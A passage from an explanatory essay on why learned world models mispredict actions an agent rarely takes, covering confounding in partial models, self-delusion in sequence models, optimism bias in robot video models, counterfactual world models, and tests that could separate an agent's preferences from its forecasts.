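For the 95% agent at the lever, the two probabilities are equal because its failures to press are random and unrelated to anything else that affects the door. But suppose a press always opens the door unless the cable behind the lever sticks, which happens in 10% of rounds. Another agent can see the cable and presses only when it is free. The door opens every time this agent presses, so $P(\text{open} \mid \text{press}) = 1$. If someone pressed the lever in every round, the door would open in only 90% of them, so $P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{press})) = 0.9$.

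### The teddy and the grizzly

The gap can be much larger. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes the FuzzyBear environment, where an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal chance. The agent sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

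The agent plans with a *partial model*, which predicts only part of what the agent will observe. Here, the model takes a sequence of actions, such as "forest, then hug", and predicts the reward without representing which bear the agent meets. Partial models are popular because predicting every observation, like each frame of a video, is slow.

Suppose the agent hugs a teddy with probability $h_T$ and a grizzly with probability $h_G$. By Bayes' theorem, the share of its hugs that go to teddies is

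$$P(\text{teddy} \mid \text{hug}) = \frac{0.5\,h_T}{0.5\,h_T + 0.5\,h_G} = \frac{h_T}{h_T + h_G}.$$

A model that fits the agent's records perfectly will therefore predict an average reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{forest, hug}] = \frac{h_T \times 1 + h_G \times (-0.5)}{h_T + h_G}.$$

The agent's policy now affects what looks like a prediction about bears. In general, if the model leaves out an intermediate state $s_1$ that the policy $\pi$ responds to, it learns

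$$p(r \mid s_0, a_0, a_1) = \sum_{s_1} \frac{p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1' \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}\; p(r \mid s_1, a_1).$$

Forcing the actions removes the policy from the formula:

$$p(r \mid s_0, do(a_0), do(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\,p(r \mid s_1, a_1).$$

A forced hug is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ on average, whichever agent supplied the records.

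| Hugs teddies | Hugs grizzlies | Prediction for "forest, then hug" | True average for a forced hug | Agent's own average per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0% | 100% | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The prediction of 1 is accurate for the agent in the top row. In a thousand visits it hugs about 500 bears, all of them teddies, and every hug gives a reward of 1. Weighting the model's predictions by how often this agent hugs and runs gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, which is the agent's average reward per visit. The same prediction is 0.75 too high for a forced hug.

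A passive network trained on the same records would make the same error, so the error doesn't involve desire. If the records came from the agent in the bottom row, the error would be pessimism instead. Rezende and colleagues worked out what a partial model would learn from each of 500 random policies, and found that the model became more unrealistically optimistic as the policies improved. So asking a skilled agent's model about a particular action, rather than the agent's general prospects, isn't enough to separate forecasts from wishes.

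### How planning goes wrong

Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. It should do so, because even an agent that always treats the bears correctly averages only 0.5 in the forest. But a planner that searches the model for the best sequence of actions finds a value of 1 for "forest, then hug", so it goes to the forest. There it will average 0.25 if it sticks to its plan whatever it meets, or at most 0.5 if it looks at the bear before deciding.

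Rezende and colleagues tested this with records from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. They trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model. Its expected reward was above 0.6, but it earned less. They add that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy.

An on-policy value estimate would have avoided this mistake. The estimated value of going to the forest, averaged over whatever the agent does next, is at most 0.5, less than 0.6. Rezende and colleagues give this as one reason MuZero coped surprisingly well in such environments, since its search also uses a correct estimate for the first action alone.

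Forcing each action in the model is only a partial solution, because it treats the agent as hugging blindly and so gives the forest a value of only 0.25. If staying at home were worth 0.4, the planner would stay there, even though an agent that looked before hugging would average 0.5 in the forest. To evaluate an agent that looks first, we have to intervene on its policy instead of its individual actions.

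### Repairs and their costs

Suppose the agent intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but explores at random, so it carries out its intention only 95% of the time. In a thousand typical visits, it hugs 475 teddies and 25 grizzlies. The average recorded reward for a hug is $(475 - 12.5)/500 = 0.925$, but we want to recover 0.25.

One way is *backdoor adjustment*. We find a variable $z$ that carries all the influence of the omitted circumstances on the action, learn a separate prediction for each value of $z$, and average them by how common those values are:

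$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid a, z).$$

The type of bear would work as $z$, but leaving it out of the model saves effort. Rezende and colleagues point out that designers can choose something simpler because they control the agent's program. They use the action the agent intends before any random exploration. In half of all visits the agent intends to hug, and a hug then has a reward of 1. In the other half it intends to run, and a hug then has a reward of −0.5. Always hugging is therefore worth 0.25 on average. The repaired model can also evaluate the policy of following the intention, which is worth 0.5. Staying home is worth 0.6, so the planner correctly chooses that.

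The drawback is that the model also has to predict $z$, and each possible value adds a branch to the search. The model can evaluate only policies that rely on $z$ and its other inputs. Every action must also occur sometimes for every value of $z$. If the agent never hugged a grizzly, there would be no data for half of the sum. Rezende and colleagues ran into this problem in a three-dimensional maze with food on a random side. At first, their repaired model correctly generated food in about half of its simulations. As the policy became more deterministic later in training, the repaired model became overoptimistic too. They recommend keeping some random exploration.

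Randomising the actions removes the problem. If a coin toss decides whether to hug, then $h_T = h_G$, the policy cancels out of the formula, and the plain average is 0.25. But this agent hugs 250 grizzlies in a thousand visits and earns 0.125 per visit, while the agent that follows its intentions 95% of the time earns 0.46. In a complex environment, an agent acting at random may also need an enormous amount of data to reach any interesting states.

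*Importance weighting* is the kind of reweighting that recovered 0.86 from the records of an agent that pressed the lever half the time. To evaluate constant hugging, we give each teddy hug a weight of $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$, each grizzly hug a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, and each escape a weight of 0. The weighted rewards add up to $500 - 250 = 250$, or 0.25 per visit. This method requires knowing the probability of each recorded action and repeating the calculation for every new policy. The large weights also make the estimate sensitive to chance. Five more or five fewer grizzly hugs, an ordinary fluctuation, would change it by 0.05. Backdoor adjustment gives a less variable estimate here because every grizzly hug gives the same reward, so one is enough to learn it.

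### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A *sequence model* predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, as a language model does with text. If it learns from recordings of an expert, it can also act by generating the expert's next move. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that a model acting this way can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

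In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't include this knowledge. The model therefore learns that either box is equally likely to be opened and that a prize always follows. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty:

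$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{open box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The model would be just as certain of a frog if the expert had always chosen the frog, so its certainty isn't evidence of wishful thinking about something it controls, though it could easily be mistaken for that. Unlike the prediction about hugs, this one is wrong even for the model's own behaviour, because the expert's choices depended on where the prize was and the model's don't. Counting prizes would show a forecast error of 0.5, but it wouldn't show that the model wished for anything.

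The error can also interfere with learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Before the model acts, it gives machine 3 a 0.2 probability of being the best. If it then picks machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, the probability rises to 0.6. If the machine doesn't pay out, the probability falls only to 0.33, so the model is still more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.2 until the loss and then falls to 0.08.

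Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of those kept choosing machine 3 while winning only five times. With intervention, all three runs came to favour the best machine.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this guess. In the training data, people who named an author usually had some reason to, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat it with more confidence.

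Douglas and colleagues also describe the opposite error. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds pays 1, starting with a heart pays 1 with probability one half, and any other sequence pays nothing. A model learns from players who choose at random, and the user then asks it to act like a winner. Only a quarter of the random players who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But if it did start with a diamond, it would choose two more and win for certain. It is too pessimistic about diamonds because its forecast reflects the random players, who do worse than it would after starting with one.

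Retraining the model on its own games corrects both kinds of error. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In the box game, the model would find frogs half the time and learn to predict them. This makes the predictions on-policy again, though it doesn't make them reliable for other policies.

According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion should be large when most of the evidence about the hidden circumstances comes from the expert's choices, and small when most of it comes from how the environment responds. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what he would have done at each step. This teaches the model to treat its own actions as interventions, but the expert has to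 be available. They left open the problem of learning the same thing from recordings alone.

### What records can't settle

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives three conditions that together make seeing an action equivalent to forcing it. The outcome recorded after an action must be the one that forcing the action would have produced (*consistency*). Given the information available to the model, the choice of action must carry no further information about what each action would lead to (*exchangeability*). Every action considered must have some chance of occurring in every situation (*positivity*).

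An agent that always presses the lever violates positivity, so its records are the same whether the door would open 10% of the time without a press or always. The agent that watches the cable violates exchangeability, and more records of the same kind won't help. To show why, Yu describes a demonstrator who acts only when a hidden coin lands heads. The records are the same whether the action or the coin produces the outcome. But if someone forced the action, the outcome would always follow in the first case and only half the time in the second.

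Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove a related limit. They ask whether the world model or the decision rule is at fault when an agent that plans with a world model does badly. Their proof uses a two-step task with three actions, which we can picture as buttons. The left button always leads to a bad room, which gives a reward of 0, and the right button always leads to a good room, which gives a reward of 1. The middle button leads to the good room with probability $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is unknown and can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's world model predicts that every button leads to the bad room. Its decision rule compares only the left and middle buttons, and chooses the left one if they tie.

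The agent therefore presses the left button every time and gets 0, exactly as its model predicted, when it could have had 1. To measure how much of this loss comes from the model, Zhu and colleagues ask what the agent would have earned by following the same rule with a perfect model. It would have pressed the middle button and averaged $1 - \lambda$. So the bad model accounts for $1 - \lambda$ of the loss, and the rule's failure to consider the right button accounts for the remaining $\lambda$.

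But $\lambda$ affects only what happens after a press of the middle button, and the agent never presses it. The records are therefore identical for every value of $\lambda$, however many rounds there are. Any estimate of the rule's share of the blame has a worst-case average error of at least 1/2, and always answering 1/2 does no worse. Knowing the decision rule and inspecting the world model don't help. In a test with 400 pairs of worlds that differed in one untried action, attribution from the passive records was 50.25% accurate, about the same as guessing. Targeted trials raised the accuracy to 100%.

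This theorem is about what to blame when an agent fails to get more of a reward that is known from the start. It therefore doesn't prove that nobody can identify an agent's preferences, and its bound of 1/2 doesn't apply to them. Inspecting the decision rule might even be enough to identify preferences, since the rule could show what the agent is choosing for.

A model can be exact about everything the agent does while its predictions for untried actions remain unconstrained. Suppose the agent that always presses has a model that gives the door a 60% chance of opening without a press, when the true chance is 10%. The agent's preference for open doors could have raised the prediction, or the network could have extrapolated badly, and the agent's records fit both explanations. Trained models do make errors of this sort. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found failures on unfamiliar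 combinations of familiar states and actions, and *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robotic model that generated a successful lift where the real lift failed.

Trying the action can resolve the ambiguity about its effects. Yu gives an example in which a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 and an untried one gives either 1 or 0. Anyone choosing from the records alone must accept an expected loss of at least 1/4 in one of the two cases, but a single trial removes that loss. When the outcome depends on chance, as it does with the door, estimating the probability takes repeated trials. The 95% agent's slips provide such trials, and because they happen at random, they show how often the door would open if someone forced the agent to leave the lever alone.

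## Do trained world models predict the results of actions the agent rarely takes?

We can learn from the 95% agent's slips how often the door opens without a press, but a neural network trained on the agent's rounds may not learn this. Training reduces the network's average error over all rounds, and only a twentieth of them are slips. A *counterfactual-action prediction* is a prediction of what would follow an action the agent did not, or would not, take. Before using such predictions to find out what an agent wants, we need to know how accurate they usually are.

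### MuZero away from its own policy

MuZero chooses moves by searching through imagined sequences of actions. Its model predicts the rewards along each sequence but not what the screen will show. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the same sequence actually earned.

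Even for the agent's own policy, the behaviour the model was best trained to predict, the errors were close to zero only over very short sequences and grew steadily with length. The longest sequences tested had ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths the model had trained on.

He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' choices became less varied.

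Copies of the same agent from different stages of training gave a similar result. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own training step. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about policies the agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value.

MuZero normally avoids much of the problem by using a *policy prior*, a network that imitates the agent's usual choices and steers the search towards them. (This is unrelated to the preference priors of active inference.) He and colleagues replaced it with one that treated all actions alike, and also ran the search without the value network. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored,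 planning did somewhat better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

These results measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they don't show that MuZero overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. But a planner that picks the sequence with the highest predicted value will tend to pick one with a large positive error, just as the agent with ten levers overestimated the lever with the best record.

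### When a model ignores the action

A model can also give the same prediction for every action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such predictions *action-marginalized*. A model that learned from the 95% agent but ignored the lever would always predict 0.86 for the door. This is the accurate on-policy forecast, so the error appears only when someone asks what a particular action would do.

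We can calculate how strongly training discourages this. A common penalty for a forecast is the *log loss*, the same $-\ln p$ known as surprise in active inference. The table compares the best model that ignores the lever with the best one that uses it.

| Probability of pressing | Average loss, ignoring the lever | Average loss, using the lever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
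| 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.080 |
| 0.999 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

As the agent becomes more consistent, a model gains less and less by learning what the lever does. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a general version of the last row. Suppose that each situation $x$ in the records comes with only one action, $\pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, we can define another that ignores the action:

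$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

The two predictors agree on every recorded case, so they have the same loss. The records therefore do not constrain the predictions for any other action.

Now suppose that the records contain pairs of cases with the same starting situation, where one action succeeds and the other fails. A predictor that ignores the action does best by giving both cases a success probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ each. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. Xu and colleagues point out that the first result allows a model to ignore the action but does not require it to. A real network might still predict untried actions well by generalising from similar situations.

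Hansen and Wang tested whether models ignore actions by shuffling the actions among different recordings and measuring how much the prediction error rose. They counted the actions as ignored if the error rose by less than 10%. They trained a model on 200 simulated control tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where the data had few examples of a given state and action. Sampling evenly from all the tasks, so that the longest recordings no longer dominated, made the model more sensitive to actions and improved its predictions.

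They also collected new data for ten unfamiliar tasks by choosing actions on which they expected the model to do badly. Fifty such recordings per task raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, whereas fifty recordings of random actions gave 0.228. Recordings of experts or of people playing gave 0.362. Each score comes from only three test episodes per task, so small differences may be noise. But the low score for random actions fits the earlier point that random behaviour may rarely reach the states that matter. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise begins its discussion of coverage with the question of whether the data contain the states and actions that later decisions will rely on.

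### Robot models that predict success

Many robot world models generate video of what should happen after a given series of movements. They learn mostly from successful demonstrations, since developers often filter out failed ones. The benchmark *MiraBench* tests what these models predict when the movements should fail. It keeps the starting scene of a successful sequence but spoils the movements in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object too early or overshooting it.

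The benchmark defines *optimism bias* as how often a model shows success after a spoiled sequence. Of the 12 model configurations tested, nine showed success more than half the time. The best configuration showed the failure in 87.2% of cases and the worst two in 12.8%.

Further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot made the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, worse at predicting failure. Before this training, it predicted success in 14% of tasks when given good movements and failure in 48.7% of cases when given spoiled ones. Afterwards, it predicted success in 92% of tasks with good movements, but failure in only 23.1% of cases with spoiled ones. A version seven times larger predicted failure from spoiled movements in only 12.8% of cases both before and after the training, so size didn't help.

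*MiraBench* explains this by saying that the model forms a strong expectation from the scene, and its prediction depends only weakly on the action. In the recordings, a gripper next to a cup usually lifts it. The model may therefore predict a lift from the first image alone, even if the movements that follow would miss the cup.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Vision-language models judged the results and agreed with human annotators in a little over 85% of cases. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/39, so each probably comes from about 39 cases. Oddly, the original DreamDojo showed success for only 14% of good sequences but about half of the spoiled ones. The two figures come from different tests, which evidently don't measure success in quite the same way.

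### Repairing a model with failures

Xu and colleagues studied the same problem using failures they had confirmed by running the movements. They tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a robot's future observations and outputs a value, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. They collected 484 verified failures in LIBERO's Goal suite. The released model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5, which the researchers counted as predicting success.

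But the model wasn't especially hopeful about bad movements. Its average value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successful sequences they came from, so it hardly distinguished the two. In a version for a two-armed robot, the researchers froze the movements, reversed them or opened both grippers, and the predicted value changed by less than 0.01. (They didn't run these altered movements to see whether they failed.)

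In their remedy, CureWM, the researchers take a successful demonstration, keep the movements up to a certain moment and alter the rest by varying amounts. They run each altered sequence and record the result. They then fine-tune the model on the failures and the altered sequences that still succeeded, without changing its design or training objective. The table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. Detection is the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successes with a value of 0.5 or less.

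| Suite | Failures rated as successes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

All the altered sequences in training came from Goal, so the improvements in Spatial and Object show some transfer to other tasks. The Goal figure of 30.2% was the best of four training runs, which ranged up to 43.0% and averaged 38%. The improvement was uneven. Detection of weak grips rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but detection of an unsteady gripper stayed near chance, and false alarms for tilted wrists rose from 35% to 68%. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the official training data, so most of the test scenes were familiar.

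The model gave nearly everything in LIBERO-10 a low value, including successes, so the first column alone makes it look more realistic than it was. Discounting probably explains the low values. The training target for a success shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so even a certain success has a target below 0.5 if it is 69 or more steps away. The tasks in LIBERO-10 are long, so a low value there may mean only that the end is far off.

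The official data already contained 300 failures among 2,000 recordings, and training on those failures more often left optimism at 78%, so a shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation. To find out which failures help, Xu and colleagues ran the original policy for 8,000 new episodes and selected 140 of its failures. They trained one model on these and another on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations, with the same number from each task. Both models also trained on the same 580 altered successes, for the same number of steps.

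| Failures added to the official data | Average value for successes | Average value for failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 |
| 140 fresh failures by the policy | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| 140 counterfactual failures | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered the model's values for all movements, while the counterfactual ones mainly lowered its values for movements that fail. This fits the argument about pairs. A counterfactual failure begins exactly like a success and then diverges, so the model has to use the movements to tell them apart. About half of the fresh failures had a matching success from the same starting position, but the movements differed from the first step.

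The researchers made the test failures with the same kinds of alteration as the counterfactual training failures, which gave them an advantage in the comparison. The two sets of training failures also differed in type and timing. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the shared beginnings caused the whole difference, or that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

The method also helped on a real robot arm that moved a cup. When the model was trained only on successes, its predicted images looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences. CureWM reduced that number to 10. But better predictions didn't always lead to better behaviour. In another simulator, one version of the training made the model more sensitive to altered movements but reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

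### Other ways to supply the missing cases

Simulators can produce many failures without damaging equipment. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated about 62,000 attempts to grasp objects, varying the gripper's position, its rotation or when it closed. They first tested how well five existing models predicted the movement of objects. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the error from copying the first image, and two models did worse than copying.

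They also tested one of the models on 100 pairs of recordings that began with the same image but continued with different movements, and measured the error in the predicted difference between the two outcomes. The original model's error was 7.35, worse than the 6.06 from predicting no difference at all. Training on the simulated attempts lowered the error to 4.34, and adding training signals about contact and surfaces lowered it to 4.17, so most of the 43.3% total reduction came from the new data.

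When half the training data showed failed attempts with a closing gripper, the model's prediction error on such attempts was 18% lower than when it trained only on successful holding. But the model trained only on successful holding was still the most accurate at predicting what happens to an object already in the gripper.

Running every altered movement takes a lot of work, even in simulation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, altered recorded movements without running them to see the results. They trained a separate model on human annotations to spot visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it, and used its scores to improve the world model. The share of generated videos with a defective interaction fell from 48.12% to 6.25%. This works for outcomes that are plainly impossible, but it can't correct a wrong probability. The door does sometimes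 open by itself, so a video of it opening without a press would show no defect. The score therefore wouldn't distinguish a model that predicts this 86% of the time from one that correctly predicts it 10% of the time.

In robot navigation, geometry can replace some experiments. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, 2026) notes that planning requires predictions about many routes, while each recorded image comes with only one. It borrows movements from other recordings and labels each by the distance from its end point to the goal. This distance can be calculated from the movements, but the label would be the same if a wall blocked the way. *OnlineWM* (2026) instead uses a simulator to find actions whose results a model predicts badly and trains the model on alternatives to them, which also helps with rare combinations of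 action and scene.

### Counterfactual world models

An ordinary world model predicts what usually follows an action. A *counterfactual world model* starts from something that has already happened and predicts how it would have turned out if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. *WhatIf* (2026) proposes one for robots. The model infers a scene's hidden physical properties, then applies every candidate action to that same scene. The paper leaves open whether this is more accurate than an equally powerful ordinary model.

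Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Look Back* when a counterfactual model should be easier to learn than an ordinary one. Suppose an agent picks a number and the environment adds random noise to it. If the agent picks 3 and the result is 8, the noise was 5, so picking 4 would have given 9. A counterfactual model only has to learn this arithmetic, whereas an ordinary model has to learn how the noise is distributed. In their experiments, the counterfactual model's advantage grew as the environment became noisier.

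They also tried a browser game in which a dinosaur has to avoid obstacles that appear at random. Here they derived the counterfactual model from an ordinary one. They worked out which random input would have produced the observed image, then changed the action and kept that input. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary one, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

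Such a model can learn only so much about a single round. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides each round, and pressing the lever opens the door if the number is below 0.9. Without a press, the door opens if the number is below 0.1 in one version, and if it is above 0.9 in another. Both versions give the same probabilities, 0.9 with a press and 0.1 without. But if the agent presses and the door stays shut, then in the first version it would have stayed shut anyway, and in the second it would have opened if the agent had left the lever alone. No experiment can show which version is correct, because the agent can't both press and not press in the same round. Kim and colleagues prove that this ambiguity doesn't bias their training method, since either version gives the right average.

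Counterfactual models still need data on the alternative action. Kim and colleagues derive a limit on the model's average error that grows with the square root of $\kappa$, the largest factor by which any input becomes more common in use than it was in training. If the training data come from the 95% agent and every question is about holding back, $\kappa$ is at least $1/0.05 = 20$. The same guarantee then requires at least twenty times as much data as when $\kappa$ is 1. If the agent always presses, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

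### Why the errors look like wishes

Several of the models in *MiraBench* were trained only to predict video and were never rewarded for a lifted cup. In this they resemble the passive network that watches the 95% agent. Their bias towards success therefore doesn't require a goal. The bias grew after more training on successes, which suggests that it came from the recordings.

Changing the recordings can also reverse the bias. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model's average value for successful sequences in the training set fell to 0.147. The errors do not always favour success, either. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested often predicted that objects would stay near their starting positions when the gripper should have pushed or turned them.

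These models most likely appear wishful because they learned from records full of successes and also predict success for actions that the records didn't cover. Value learning from fixed data has a similar problem with extrapolation. Both problems can occur without hidden circumstances that make observing an action different from forcing it.

The same explanation would apply to the agent that always presses, whose model gives the door a 60% chance of opening without a press when the true chance is 10%. In the model's training data, the door opened after 90% of presses and there were no cases without a press, so an estimate between 10% and 90% is unsurprising. The agent may still want the door open, but the overestimate of 50 percentage points is poor evidence of that unless the model has been accurate about other actions the agent doesn't take.

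## Which tests could separate a preference from a forecast?

Suppose a number inside the agent tracks the door and is 0.86. It could be an accurate forecast or a preference prior that the agent fulfils by pressing the lever 95% of the time. Both explanations fit the agent's ordinary rounds, so a useful test has to change something that affects forecasts and preferences differently, such as how often the door opens or how much an open door is worth.

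The table shows what the number should be after several such changes. "After training" means the agent has gone through many rounds of the new kind and kept learning from them.

| Change | Forecast that has learned what each action leads to | Forecast trained only on the agent's usual rounds | Preference prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Nobody can press the lever | 0.10 | May stay at 0.86 | 0.86 |
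| Nobody can press the lever, after training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Another policy presses in 5% of rounds, after training | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| The door opens in 90% of rounds whatever anyone does, after training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| An open door becomes worthless, with the same rate of pressing | 0.86 | 0.86 | Falls to 0.50 |

### Bolting the lever

The simplest change is to bolt the lever in place, which makes the true chance of an open door 0.1. The 95% agent has seen what happens without a press, because it occasionally fails to press the lever. A forecast based on those cases should fall to 0.1 once the agent sees the bolt, while a preference prior should stay at 0.86.

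If the number stays high, it could still be a forecast, because networks often predict badly in cases that their training didn't cover. To tell whether it is a forecast or a preference, we can let the agent learn from rounds with the bolted lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, a forecast that started at 0.86 would average 0.37 after ten rounds, 0.19 after twenty and 0.10 after fifty, while a preference prior that the agent stores separately wouldn't change.

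This test works only if the agent is still learning, and many networks stop learning once their developers release them. We can check this by making the lamp light 10% of the time instead of 50% during the same rounds. If the lamp forecast falls to 0.1 and the door number stays at 0.86, a general failure to learn can't explain why the door number didn't change.

A falling number isn't conclusive either. An agent that learns its preferences by tallying outcomes, the method Junker and colleagues criticise, would gradually come to prefer a shut door. To tell this agent from a forecaster, we have to see what it does when it has another way to open the door.

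### Another way to open the door

Suppose the door also has a stiff handle that opens it 60% of the time. The agent has learned this but normally uses the lever, which works better. If we bolt the lever, an agent that wants the door open should turn the handle. An agent that wants only to hear the lever squeak has no reason to, so this test separates two goals that produce the same behaviour in ordinary rounds.

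If the agent turns the handle in 95% of rounds, an accurate forecast for the door is $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575$. The forecast thus goes from 0.86 with the lever to about 0.58 with only the handle, and to 0.10 with neither. What the agent does and what happens to the number are separate pieces of evidence:

| | The agent turns the handle | The agent ignores the handle |
|---|---|---|
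| The number falls to match what happens | It is probably a forecast, and the agent's goal lies elsewhere | It is probably a forecast, and the agent may have pressed the lever from habit |
| The number stays at 0.86 | It could be a preference prior | It may have no influence on what the agent does |

If the number is a tallied preference, the agent should turn the handle less as the number falls, but if it is only a forecast, the agent should keep turning the handle after the number stops changing.

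How the agent learned about the handle also matters. If it earned rewards for turning the handle during practice, turning it may have become a second habit. A stricter test would let the agent learn what the handle does while opening the door earns no reward, then restore the reward and bolt the lever. The agent could then choose the handle straight away only by combining what it knows about the handle with the value of an open door. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action by this combination of causal knowledge and value.

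Changing the number directly and watching the agent's behaviour may not settle the question, because a forecast can also drive action. Yu describes *world-action models*, which learn from demonstrations, predict a future outcome and then choose an action that usually goes with it. Suppose such a model has learned from the 95% agent. In 86% of rounds it predicts an open door and then presses with probability $0.855/0.86 \approx 0.994$. In the other 14% it predicts a shut door and presses with probability $0.095/0.14 \approx 0.679$. Overall, it presses 95% of the time, like the agent it learned from.

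This model would press 99.4% of the time if we raised its forecast to 1, and 67.9% of the time if we lowered it to 0. The forecast therefore affects behaviour much as a goal would, although the model only imitates someone else's actions. Yu thinks the important question is whether a controller compares the futures that different actions would bring.

### Someone else at the lever

We can also let another agent work the lever, as long as its choices don't depend on the state of the cable. If the new agent presses 5% of the time, the door opens in 14% of rounds, and if it always presses, the door opens in 90%. Once the first agent has learned how the new one behaves, its forecast should fall in the first case and rise in the second. A preference prior should stay the same in both. A biased belief might rise and fall in the same way as the forecast but remain too high, for example at 0.24 and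 1.

A value estimate needs more careful interpretation, because 0.86 is still the correct estimate of what the original agent would get if it were at the lever. A critic that keeps this estimate while another agent presses isn't necessarily wrong. We can expect its estimate to reach 0.14 only after we train it to predict the new agent's returns.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists who study animal learning have long used similar tests. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives their usual definition, that an action is goal-directed if it depends on the goal's current value and on the causal link between the action and its outcome. They test the first condition with *outcome devaluation*, which lowers the goal's value, and the second with *contingency degradation*, which weakens the causal link.

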